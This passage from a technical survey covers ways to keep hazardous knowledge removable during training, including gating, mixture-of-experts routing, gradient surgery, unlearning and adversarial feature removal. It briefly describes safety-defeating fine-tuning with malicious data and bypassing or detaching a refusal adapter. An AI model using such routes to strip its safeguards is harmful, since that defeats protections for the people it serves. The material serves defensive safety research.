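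The weakness is that the gradient belongs to a different function from the one the network computes. Suppose s is 0.4, the expert's output is 5 and the correct answer is 1. The closed gate gives 0, which is too low, so the gradient update raises s past the 0.5 threshold. The layer now outputs 5, which is further from 1 than 0 was, and the next update closes the gate again. A soft gate could settle at 0.2, but the hard gate keeps opening and closing, and the example trains the expert each time the gate opens.

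Gumbel-softmax replaces the hard choice with a random soft one. It adds noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax. As τ falls toward 0, the largest gate approaches 1 and the others approach 0. This noise distribution makes the probability that an expert has the largest gate equal to its ordinary softmax gate.

A low temperature therefore prevents less leakage than it appears to. With gates of 0.9 and 0.1 and no noise, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 would cut the kept expert's gate to about 0.01. With noise, the kept expert still gets the larger gate in 10% of draws, and at a low temperature it learns from those draws at nearly full strength, so its average coefficient is still about 0.1. The gates' gradients are also usually close to zero at low temperatures, but occasionally very large.

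A gate can instead start soft and harden as training goes on.

### Hard Attention to the Task

*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task* (HAT; Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018) used a hardening gate to stop a network from forgetting old tasks while it learned new ones. HAT's problem closely resembles the separation problem, because data from the new task must not change the units that old tasks use, which are like kept parameters.

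For each task, every unit has a trainable number e and a gate

a = σ(s·e)

where σ is the sigmoid. At the start of each pass through the data, s is close to 0 and all gates are near 0.5. By the end of the pass s has risen to 400, so the gates are nearly all 0 or 1. After a task, HAT stores its final gates. When a later task trains the weight between two units, HAT multiplies the gradient by

1 − min(a_in, a_out)

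using the highest gate that any earlier task gave each unit. A weight is frozen only if earlier tasks used the units at both of its ends. Other weights can change safely, because an old task switches off at least one of the units they connect.

With s at 400, a unit with e = 0.005 has a gate of 0.88 and a coefficient of 0.12. At e = 0.02, the coefficient is about 0.0003. When e is above roughly 0.045, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the coefficient is exactly 0. The values of e start with a spread of about 1, so most used units probably end up with hard protection. Serrà and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent, so the few small coefficients that remained did shrink the updates.

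They measured interference on eight image classification tasks learned in sequence, in ten random orders. Their score is 0 if the network does as well as one trained on all the tasks together, and −1 if it does no better than chance.

| Method | Protection of earlier tasks | After 2 tasks | After 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | −0.20 | −0.66 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Penalty on changing important weights | −0.08 | −0.25 |
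| PathNet | Frozen modules | −0.09 | −0.17 |
| Progressive networks | Frozen columns, one per task | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| HAT | Nearly binary mask | −0.02 | −0.06 |

The soft penalty let damage build up as tasks accumulated. The design of PathNet and progressive networks prevents forgetting, so they trail HAT only because they learn the tasks less well. HAT's lead over them is therefore little evidence of which method interferes less.

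Serrà and colleagues also tried schedules in which s rises to infinity, which makes the masks truly binary and rules out forgetting, but these versions performed worse overall. Even in the main version, hardening the gates weakened their gradients so much that the values of e barely moved. The researchers corrected this by dividing out the effect of the changing s and rescaling the gradient.

These results are good evidence that a mask can start soft, become nearly hard, and protect what a network has already learned. They are weaker evidence about leakage, because the score measures only damage to old tasks. A new task could leave information in an old task's weights without lowering accuracy on the old task.

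A network with hard masks can also run out of free units. *AdaHAT* (2026) replaces HAT's near-zero coefficients with small adaptive ones and reports better results, especially on long sequences of tasks. Accepting a little interference in exchange for more capacity makes sense for a developer who wants every task to work. But it again lets later tasks change the weights that earlier tasks use, which is a problem for a developer who plans to delete the later tasks.

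### Expert collapse

Unlike HAT's gates, which stay fixed after each task, a mixture-of-experts router keeps learning throughout training. Shazeer and colleagues observed that it tends to settle on the same few experts. Those experts receive more gradient and improve faster, so the router selects them even more. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) shows that in a model with two experts, this feedback alone can abruptly shift the router from balanced to lopsided use.

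A rough version fits on one line. Let p be the share of tokens that the first expert receives, and suppose its lead in logits settles at κ times its lead in share:

p = σ(κ·(2p − 1))

An even split always solves this equation, but it is stable only while κ is below 2. At κ = 2.1, the favored expert ends up with a little over two-thirds of the tokens, and at κ = 3 with about 93%. Small early differences determine which expert is favored. If it is a kept expert, most of the unwanted learning goes into the deployed model.

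### Balancing the load

The standard remedy is an extra loss that rewards even use. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives the common form for n experts:

L_balance = n · (f_1·P_1 + f_2·P_2 + … + f_n·P_n)

Here f_i is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and P_i is its average gate. The value is 1 when the experts are used evenly, and would be 1.8 if one of two experts took every token with an average gate of 0.9. The paper notes that a stronger balancing loss can harm the main task when its gradients conflict with specialization.

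Load balancing can also conflict with separation. Suppose one of eight experts is removable and hazardous text makes up 1% of the tokens. Perfect balance would send 12.5% of all tokens to the removable expert, so at least 92% of what it processed would be harmless, and deleting it would damage ordinary abilities. If hazardous text made up 30% of a batch, at least 58% of the hazardous text would have to go to kept experts.

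Memory limits cause a similar problem. In many implementations, each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens, and the rest skip the layer. Zoph and colleagues trained with 32 experts, each with room for 25% more than an even share, or about 3.9% of the tokens. If 10% of the tokens in a batch were hazardous and a top-1 router sent them all to one removable expert, around 61% of them would skip that expert but still update the shared layers.

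Newer methods balance the load without an extra gradient. Loss-free balancing adds an adjustable bias to each expert's logit when the router selects experts. After each batch, the bias goes down for overloaded experts and up for underloaded ones. Even so, *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes the older balancing loss as still dominant for large models.

Biases can move a token between experts for reasons unrelated to its content. Suppose a hazardous token has a logit of 2.00 for an overloaded removable expert and 1.99 for an underloaded kept one. If each batch lowers the removable expert's bias by 0.001 and raises the kept expert's by the same amount, the router will send the token to the kept expert after six batches.

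The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that routing at scale could still become unstable late in training, even with bias updates of that size, a balancing loss with a relatively high weight and a further penalty on large logits. Beam's developers then gradually reduced the bias updates to zero, which they report made routing significantly more stable.

### Large logits and changing routes

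Zoph and colleagues introduced the router z-loss, which penalizes large router logits because they magnify rounding errors, which can make the training loss suddenly diverge. For each token, the penalty is the square of the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

In their tests, all three runs with the z-loss were stable and their quality was slightly better, while only four of six runs without it were stable. The difference in stability could be chance, since if the z-loss had no effect and two-thirds of runs were stable anyway, all three would still be stable about 30% of the time. *OLMoE* (2024) also found fewer loss spikes and better results with the z-loss, though training ran about 2% slower.

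The z-loss doesn't force gates to be soft, so a developer could use it alongside nearly hard gates. Logits of 10 and 0 give a penalty of about 100, while logits of 0 and −10 give exactly the same gates and almost no penalty. But "stable" in these tests means only that the loss did not diverge, so a run can count as stable even if hazardous tokens keep switching between experts.

StableMoE (2022) is designed to reduce that wandering, known as routing fluctuation. It first trains a router along with the model and copies its behavior into a small separate router, then freezes the small router for the rest of training. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a router based on an already trained model to supervise the new one, also to make routing steadier.

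Freezing a router helps separation because training can no longer open a closed route. But it also freezes the router's mistakes, so every hazardous token that the router sends to a kept expert will keep going there. Nor can freezing undo what the kept experts learned before the routes settled.

Some designs avoid the discrete choice entirely. In Soft MoE, from 2023, each expert processes weighted averages of all the tokens in an input, so every token contributes some gradient to every expert. SMEAR, from the same year, averages the experts' parameters and runs the single merged expert:

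θ_merged = p_1·θ_1 + p_2·θ_2 + … + p_n·θ_n

The gradient for expert i's parameters is then p_i times the gradient for the merged parameters. With a gate of 0.9 on the expert to be removed and 0.1 on the kept expert, the kept expert again gets a tenth of the unwanted gradient on every example. Because no gate ever closes completely, these designs train smoothly but are a poor basis for removal.

A gate can be continuous and still reach exactly zero. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) mentions ReLU gates as one remedy for the jumps that top-k selection causes in the output. An expert's coefficient equals its logit when the logit is positive and 0 otherwise, so the output doesn't jump when the gate opens. However, the router's weights still change with every input for which the gate is open, so an expert that is closed to hazardous text now may later open to it.

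### Experts assigned by data source

A developer can avoid most of these problems by assigning experts by the source of the text. One example is DEMix, whose removable subnetworks failed to absorb unflagged text in the test described earlier. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on eight sources, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. Each source had its own expert in every block, and all eight experts shared the attention layers and embeddings.

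They tested removing experts, which is unusual in research on experts. For each source, they compared the full model, the same model without that source's expert, and a new model trained on old books instead of that source. The table gives each model's perplexity on that source.

| Source | Full model | Expert removed | Never trained on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
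| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| News articles (RealNews) | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing an expert took away most of what the model had gained from that expert's source. For court opinions, removal raised the loss by about 91% of the gap between the full and untrained models. For medical papers, the figure was about 71%, probably because the shared layers had also trained on medical text at full strength and kept the rest of the gain. For news, the model did worse without the expert than if it had never seen the source, perhaps because the shared layers had come to depend on the expert.

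The tested model uses 125 million parameters on any one text and has 512 million in total, which implies about 55 million per expert and 70 million in the shared layers. More than half of the parameters that process a medical paper therefore remain after the medical expert is removed. In the largest version, about 37% would remain. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removal doesn't guarantee forgetting, and they ran no relearning test.

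Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) close this gap in *FlexOlmo* by freezing the shared layers. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text. Each owner of a restricted dataset then copied the model's feedforward layers, the part that becomes an expert, and trained the copy on 50 billion tokens of restricted text. The public expert and the attention layers were used in the forward pass but did not change.

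The router is also modular, with one matrix row per expert. Each row starts as an average of document embeddings from its expert's dataset and then trains with the expert. To assemble the final model, the developers stack the rows and place the experts side by side. To remove a dataset, they delete its expert and row. Restricted text has a coefficient of exactly 0 on all parameters outside its own expert and row, so the remaining parameters are the same as if the dataset had never existed.

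An optional last step weakens this guarantee slightly. Shi and colleagues tuned the whole router on public documents that a classifier had picked for their resemblance to the restricted data. This step doesn't train on the restricted text, but the text influences which documents train the other experts' rows, and its expert takes part in the forward pass. Skipping the step lowered the average score in a test with four experts from 47.8 to 46.7, which seems a small loss in exchange for a clean removal.

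The frozen public expert also improved quality. When Shi and colleagues trained experts separately, without it in the forward pass, the average score dropped to 38.8. Training with the public expert may explain why their experts combined well, while the independently trained add-ons that Roland and colleagues tested interfered with one another. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with unrestricted access to the same data scored 51.5 but took about twice the training compute.

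Most of FlexOlmo's evaluation concerns such scores, but Shi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could extract training documents while the expert was still attached. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematical documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations nearly matched the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for a model trained on the public text and then only on the mathematics data, 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen the mathematics data.

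As with filtering, removing a dataset does not necessarily remove a skill. The public model had no news dataset but scored 76.0 on writing news, against 80.7 for the full model with eight experts. The public text was much less effective for learning mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. The method also depends on complete labels, because any restricted document mistakenly included in the public text trains every shared parameter before a removable expert exists.

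### A continuous gate on a safety adapter

*CLEAR* (2026) combines a frozen model with a soft gate, but uses them for the opposite purpose. The separate module holds behavior that the developers want, namely refusing harmful requests, and the freeze protects the model's other abilities from safety training. Before the model answers, a small network examines its internal values and produces a gate g between 0 and 1. An adapted layer with weight matrix W then computes

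h' = (W + g·ΔW)·h

where ΔW is a LoRA correction trained only on harmful requests paired with safe replies. The gate trains on labels for harmful and harmless requests, so unlike an ordinary router it has a direct reason to tell them apart.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. HarmBench measures how often harmful requests succeed, GSM8K tests school mathematics and MMLU tests general knowledge.

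| Training | Successful harmful requests | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.3% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 2.0% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| LoRA, always on | 0.0% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| CLEAR | 0.5% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gate preserved most of the mathematics but none of the general knowledge, where CLEAR did slightly worse than the adapter that was always on. The model's answers can change even when the original weights are frozen, because a sigmoid gate is never exactly zero.

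The gate's value also may not reflect the strength of the correction, because halving g and doubling ΔW leaves the output unchanged. A gate of 0.1 may still apply a strong correction. CLEAR limits this problem by penalizing large values of ΔW, and its results got slightly worse without the penalty.

In CLEAR's tests on the Qwen2.5 models, the average gate value was only 0.09 higher for unsafe requests than for safe ones in the smallest model, and 0.24 higher in the largest. The smallest model still kept its mathematics score. The gate can't be the main reason for this unless mathematics problems received much lower gate values than those safe requests did.

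This design leaves any hazardous knowledge in the model. As the paper acknowledges, a harmful request that receives a low gate value bypasses the adapter. Anyone who can edit the model can also detach the adapter and recover the original. CLEAR's tests measure refusals and general ability, so they don't show whether knowledge has been removed.

Gates trained without labels can settle into a state the developer did not intend. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) added gated pathways to frozen models that process images and text. The gate closed in all 15 runs on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. On another model it closed in all three runs, and forcing it open never helped. The added signal apparently did little to lower the loss, so training closed the gate. A removable module behind such a gate could stay nearly unused while the kept parameters learned the unwanted material.

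*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) uses a hard switch instead. Its adapters add audio to a frozen model, and for text the code returns the frozen layer's output without running the adapter. Automated tests confirm that text results are bit-for-bit identical to the frozen model's, and that only the adapters and the parts connecting them receive gradients. The switch can be this strict because the input type is always known, whereas CLEAR has to estimate whether a request is harmful.

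## Gradient surgery between tasks

Gradient surgery lets every task update the shared parameters but changes the direction of the updates, whereas a gate changes how strongly an example trains a module. To use gradient surgery for separation, a developer would treat the flagged examples as one task and all other examples as another.

### The projection rule

Yu and colleagues call two gradients conflicting if their dot product is negative, meaning that the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. A small step on either task then raises the loss on the other. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

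g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) · g_j

If the dot product of two tasks' gradients is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves both unchanged. With more than two tasks, it repeats the projection against the other tasks in random order.

Suppose the wanted gradient on two kept parameters is (1, 0) and the unwanted gradient is (−1, 2). They conflict because their dot product, −1, is negative. Projection turns the unwanted gradient into (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the wanted one. This reduces its length from about 2.24 to 2, or about 89% of the original. PCGrad also projects the wanted gradient, giving (0.8, 0.4), and the two projected gradients add up to (0.8, 2.4).

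The table shows how much each way of combining the gradients lowers the two losses in one small step, as a multiple of the learning rate.

| Method | Combined gradient | Fall in wanted loss | Fall in unwanted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (0, 2) | 0 | 4 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 2.4) | 0.8 | 4 |
| Projecting only the unwanted gradient | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Hard mask | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 |

In ordinary training, the unwanted gradient cancels all progress on the wanted task. PCGrad restores most of that progress, but the network still learns the unwanted task as fast as in ordinary training.

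*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) explains why by proving that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a number that is never below 1. Here, (0.8, 2.4) is 2 times the wanted gradient plus 1.2 times the unwanted one. If the developer projects only the unwanted gradient, the multipliers are 2 and 1. Either way, PCGrad protects the wanted task by strengthening its gradient, and the unwanted gradient keeps a multiplier of at least 1.

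Gradient surgery changes nothing when the two gradients have a positive dot product. For example, an unwanted gradient of (1, 2) has a dot product of 1 with the wanted gradient (1, 0), so it passes through unchanged. The passage on how viruses enter cells would be another example, because it helps both medical students and attackers.

Projection also protects the wanted task only to first order. A step at right angles to the wanted gradient can still raise the wanted loss if the loss curves upward in that direction, and the gradient changes after every step. Yu and colleagues prove that for two tasks with convex losses, PCGrad ends either at the best solution or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed, so each projection removes the whole gradient and training stops. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice because gradients from small batches are noisy.

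### Projecting away from a stored subspace

Continual learning, in which a network learns tasks one after another, uses projection with stored information about earlier tasks. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) stores gradients of the network's outputs on examples from old tasks and removes any component along those gradients from each new update. This keeps the outputs on those examples unchanged to first order.

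Storing gradients is a serious obstacle. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) explains that the memory and the computation per update both grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of parameters. A thousand gradients for a billion-parameter model, at four bytes per number, would take 4 terabytes.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) keeps a more compact record by storing the main directions of each layer's inputs instead of gradients. This works because an example's gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the error at the layer's output multiplied by the layer's input, so every update lies in the space spanned by the inputs. If an update ΔW is orthogonal to an old input x, then ΔW·x = 0 and the layer's response to x does not change.

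A developer could instead store the input directions of flagged examples and remove them from every later update. The kept parameters could then hardly change their response to those inputs. Unlike a mask, this would also restrict what the network learns from unflagged examples whose inputs lie along the same directions. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) does something similar for models that receive a series of unlearning requests. It builds subspaces from the material already unlearned, so that later updates don't disturb the earlier removals.

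The projection also slows learning from wanted examples that share directions with unwanted ones. Suppose a layer receives the input (1, 0) on unwanted text and (1, 1) on wanted text. After the projection, an update from wanted text can change only the weights on the second number, so the layer's response to wanted text changes half as fast. If wanted and unwanted inputs were nearly parallel, the layer would learn almost nothing from wanted text.

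A stored subspace also leaves out part of the signal. To save memory, developers keep only the strongest directions, often just enough of them to cover a chosen share of the signal's squared length. If that share is 90%, the part left out has about 32% of the signal's length, because the square root of 0.10 is about 0.32.

How much of the gradient the strongest directions cover depends on the data. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found that when a model trains to refuse harmful requests, the gradients concentrate in a few directions. Their method, GOAL, removes these directions from the gradients of harmless questions that look risky, to stop the model from refusing them. Compared with the next-best methods, it improved results on such questions by up to 14.03% in relative terms, and safety by up to 1.20%. But refusal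 is a fairly uniform behavior, and a whole subject such as virology would probably need many more directions.

The stored directions also go out of date as the network changes. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove that the method resists forgetting in an idealized setting where the network's gradients hardly change during training, but they stress that real networks depart from this setting. A developer could recompute the directions periodically, but would need to keep the flagged data to do so.

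### Adam and right angles

Even a perfect projection may not survive the optimizer. Take a protected gradient of (1, 1) and a projected gradient of (1, −1). Their dot product is 0, so under plain gradient descent a small step along the second doesn't change the protected loss. But Adam, as explained earlier, gives each parameter its own scale. If the scales are 1 and 0.1, the step becomes (1, −0.1), and its dot product with the protected gradient is

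1·1 + 1·(−0.1) = 0.9

The step now changes the protected loss to first order. Here it lowers the loss, but a projected gradient of (−1, 1) would raise it by the same amount. Similarly, if (1, 1) were a stored unwanted direction, the scaling would put back some of what the projection had removed.

A hard mask doesn't have this problem, because a gradient of 0 on a parameter stays 0 when it is rescaled. *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization* (2025) explains that methods such as Adam are sensitive to the choice of axes, while plain gradient descent behaves the same if the axes are rotated. Each parameter is one axis, so a mask follows the axes, but a projection usually cuts across them.

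Adam adds a further error. *Improved optimization strategies for deep Multi-Task Networks* (2021) shows that its running averages of past gradients carry one task's updates into steps meant for another. A gradient that was orthogonal to the protected one when Adam received it may no longer be orthogonal a few steps later.

The obvious fix is to project the final step, after Adam has applied its scales and momentum. In the example, this turns (1, −0.1) into (0.55, −0.55), which is again perpendicular to (1, 1). PCGrad, by Yu and colleagues, instead projects the gradient first and then passes it to whichever optimizer the developer uses, including Adam.

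### Gating by gradient similarity

A developer can also use the angle between two tasks' gradients to decide whether to apply one of them at all. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) consider a network with a main task and an auxiliary task that matters only if it helps the main one. They compare two rules for the auxiliary gradient's coefficient on the shared parameters. The thresholded rule sets the coefficient to 1 if the cosine of the angle is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise. The weighted rule sets it to the cosine itself, or to 0 if the cosine is negative.

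For the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 2), the cosine is about −0.45. The thresholded and weighted rules both give the second gradient a coefficient of 0, while PCGrad gives it a coefficient of 1.2. If the second gradient is (1, 2) instead, the cosine is about 0.45, and the coefficient is 1 under the thresholded rule and about 0.45 under the weighted rule.

Du and colleagues prove that the weighted rule still converges on the main task if the steps are small enough, and state that the same holds for the thresholded rule. They use the thresholded rule in most of their experiments because small batches make the cosine noisy, and its sign is easier to estimate than its exact value.

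They tested both rules on agents in 1,000 pairs of small grid worlds. Each agent could imitate a teacher trained in a version of its world with an extra reward, worth 10 points, that the agent's own world lacked, so the teacher's advice was useful at first and harmful later. After 10,000 steps, agents that ignored the teacher and agents that simply added the two gradients both scored slightly more than 1 point, while agents trained with either rule scored about 3. The test gives little reason to prefer the hard choice to the soft one. When the teacher was perfect, both rules did worse than adding the gradients, because noise made them reject good advice.

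Neither rule would work well for separation. Both block the auxiliary gradient only when it conflicts with the main one, and knowledge can be hazardous without conflicting with the main task. Blocking can also start late. In one test with two unrelated image categories, the thresholded rule did not begin to block the harmful auxiliary task until around step 15,000. The main task later recovered, which was enough for Du and colleagues' purpose, but the rule did not remove what the shared parameters had already learned from the auxiliary task.

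### Splitting the conflicted layers

In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether surgery makes conflicts less frequent. They trained a network on images that each contain a handwritten digit and an item of clothing, with one task for each. In ordinary joint training, the two tasks' gradients had a cosine similarity below −0.01 on about 12.6% of steps. PCGrad reduced the number of such steps by only 3.7%, and CAGrad, a later method, left the number almost unchanged.

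These conflicts were also very mild, with the cosine below −0.03 on only 1.25% of steps. At −0.03, a projection removes less than 0.05% of a gradient's length, so for most of the run PCGrad was almost the same as ordinary training.

Recon changes the network instead. It trains the network for a while, counts how often the tasks' gradients conflict in each layer, and gives each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts. It then trains the new network from scratch. On the digit and clothing images, Recon cut the number of steps with a cosine below −0.01 by 67% to 80%, depending on the training method it was combined with, and made the network only 1.4% larger.

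| Training | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 98.37% | 89.63% |
| Joint training | 97.42% | 88.82% |
| Joint training with Recon | 98.13% | 89.26% |
| PCGrad | 97.37% | 88.68% |
| PCGrad with Recon | 98.30% | 89.77% |

The choice of layers mattered. When Shi and colleagues split the same number of randomly chosen layers, severe conflicts in the remaining shared layers became more frequent and accuracy fell.

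This is one of the few direct comparisons of a hard and a soft method in the same network, and the hard method clearly did better. In the split layers, each task has a coefficient of exactly 0 on the other's copy. But Recon split only 1.4% of the shared parameters here, and at most 13% on the other datasets. A developer who deleted one task's copies would keep the layers that were still shared, which had learned from both tasks at full strength. Recon also chooses which layers to split by how much the tasks' gradients conflict, so a layer where the wanted and unwanted tasks agree stays shared, even if it holds the knowledge that the developer wants to remove.

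### Gains over a weighted sum

Yu and colleagues expect PCGrad to help most when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the loss curves sharply. They report an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multitask reinforcement learning. Other methods balance tasks more gently. GradNorm, for example, adjusts each task's weight according to the size of its gradients. If a developer deliberately scaled down an unwanted task, GradNorm would tend to scale it back up.

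*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, which looks for a step close to the average gradient that also helps the task making the least progress. The paper criticizes PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step. PCGrad also depends on the random order of its projections to work well, which, according to the paper, suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

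Two papers from 2022 question whether any of these methods works better than adding up the losses. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several rivals with a plain sum, using standard techniques against overfitting. No method consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or in simulated robot tasks. PCGrad's reported advantage on the robot tasks disappeared once Kurin and colleagues normalized the rewards and stabilized training. PCGrad was also about 35 times slower per pass through the data on a benchmark with 40 tasks, because it computes a separate gradient for each task.

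In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) compared the methods with weighted sums of the task losses. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese with nine different weightings, and plotted the loss on one language against the loss on the other. PCGrad, GradNorm and three other methods all fell on the same curve as the weighted sums. The task weights these methods assigned hardly changed during most runs, which helps explain the result. For French and Romanian, a weighting of 0.3 to 0.7 did better on new text than any of the multi-task methods.

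They suspect that many reported gains come from poorly tuned baselines. On the benchmark with 40 tasks, published error rates for a plain weighted sum range from 8.71% to 9.99%, a spread larger than most of the claimed improvements. In their own tests, the weighted sum had an error of 9.23% and PCGrad 9.35%.

One theoretical objection is that a weighted sum of the losses may be unable to reach some of the best possible tradeoffs between tasks. If every loss is convex, some weighting can reach each of them, but *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that this fails in general, even for simple linear networks with shared layers. The paper does not show that PCGrad would find the missing tradeoffs, and it warns that its theory and the experiments on modern networks are not directly comparable. Xin and colleagues also acknowledge that trying many weightings takes a great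 deal of computing.

The dispute matters for separation because surgery is a form of weighting, as Kurin and colleagues prove. If fixed weights work as well as surgery, a developer with accurate flags has little reason to project an unwanted gradient, because they can give it a weight of 0 instead.

### Safe fine-tuning and unlearning

Surgery is more useful when the developer has no flags. Some companies let customers fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, and a few malicious examples in that data can undo the safety training. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) introduced SafeGrad for this situation. At each step, SafeGrad computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a small trusted set of harmful requests. The second gradient trains the model to keep its original answers to those requests. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad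 projects only the customer's gradient before adding the two.

The experiments fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-4B on a film-review sentiment dataset mixed with 5% to 25% malicious examples. The table shows averages over the five mixtures. PTST trains without a safety prompt and adds one afterward, and SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data.

| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Accuracy on the customer's task |
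|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| SafeInstr | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| PTST | 11.70% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 4.02% | 93.71% |

SafeGrad's rate of unsafe answers stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% as the share of malicious data rose, while SafeInstr's rose from 3.1% to 37.5%. SafeGrad needed only twenty trusted examples. It has an advantage over a mask because it doesn't need a detector to find the malicious examples.

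With 25% malicious data, the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was about −0.05, so removing the conflict by projection shortens the customer's gradient by only about 0.1%. The projection probably has a larger effect on the weight of the safety gradient. It is equivalent to adding a multiple of the safety gradient to the customer's gradient, and that multiple grows as the customer's gradient gets longer relative to the safety gradient. If the customer's gradient were 100 times as long, a cosine of −0.05 would raise the safety gradient's weight from 1 to 6.

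The natural comparison would therefore be a weighted sum of the same two losses with a larger fixed weight, but Yi and colleagues don't include one in their main results. Part of the gain also comes from the choice of safety loss. In a test with 20% malicious data, the model gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time when SafeGrad trained it to match its original probabilities, and 11.7% of the time when SafeGrad trained it on written refusals.

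Yi and colleagues show that the cosine is exactly 0 after surgery, but they measure it before AdamW rescales the gradient, so the actual steps may not be at right angles. The low rates of unsafe answers suggest that the rescaling did little harm here. But those rates only measure how the model answers, and a model can learn from the malicious examples and still refuse.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects general ability from safety training. The researchers estimate gradients on small sets of general tasks, refresh them periodically, and remove the estimated directions from each safety gradient. The average gain across safety and general tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They describe replaying old data and penalizing change as soft constraints that their method improves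 on. Their projection is also soft by the definition used here, and they claim only first-order protection.

In unlearning, gradient surgery usually protects the wanted knowledge too. It aims to prevent the damage that gradient ascent does when wanted and unwanted gradients overlap, a problem *UNO* (2025) also addresses. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) removes the component of the unlearning gradient that opposes the gradient on retained data. If the two gradients are exactly opposed, nothing remains and unlearning stops, so the paper allows a chosen amount of conflict. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) describes a range of such methods, some of which enforce orthogonality by projection while others encourage it with a penalty.

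Protecting general knowledge limits how much hazardous knowledge these methods can remove. When hazardous and harmless biology knowledge depend on the same directions in parameter space, gradient surgery drops the part of the unlearning update along those directions, so the model keeps its general biology knowledge and any hazardous knowledge that depends on it.

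## Adversarial removal of features and other penalties

Sometimes the unwanted signal is a feature of every example, such as the demographic group of a tweet's author. Developers then try to train the network so that its internal values do not reveal the feature, because filtering out or masking every example would leave nothing to learn from. They still need to label each example with its group.

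### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, wanted an image classifier trained on one collection of images to work on another. In one test, they had labeled images of handwritten digits and unlabeled images of the same kind of digits blended into color photographs. If the network's internal values did not reveal which collection an image came from, a classifier trained on the labeled images should also work on the unlabeled ones.

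Their network has three parts. An encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, a task head predicts the digit from that list, and an adversary predicts which collection the image came from. Each step makes three updates:

θ_task ← θ_task − η · ∇L_task

θ_adv ← θ_adv − η · ∇L_adv

θ_enc ← θ_enc − η · (∇L_task − λ · ∇L_adv)

The task head and the adversary each minimize their own prediction loss. The encoder also minimizes the task head's loss, but the minus sign in front of λ trains it to raise the adversary's loss. In code, an extra layer between the encoder and the adversary multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass.

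Early in training the adversary's gradient is mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise λ gradually. If p is the fraction of training completed, then

λ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 at the halfway point.

Accuracy on the digits blended into photographs rose from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labeled images of that kind. The method failed to transfer from handwritten digits to photographed house numbers. These figures measure how well the classifier transfers, but an encoder can transfer well while still revealing where an image came from.

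### An adversary at chance

The encoder learns to remove only the information that the current adversary uses. Suppose it outputs (1, 1) for people in one group and (−1, −1) for people in the other. An adversary with the weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first and gets 0 for everyone, so it does no better than chance, even though either number alone identifies the group. The reversed gradient then moves the outputs to, for example, (0.9, 1.1) and (−0.9, −1.1). A new classifier that adds the two numbers separates the groups perfectly both before and after this step.

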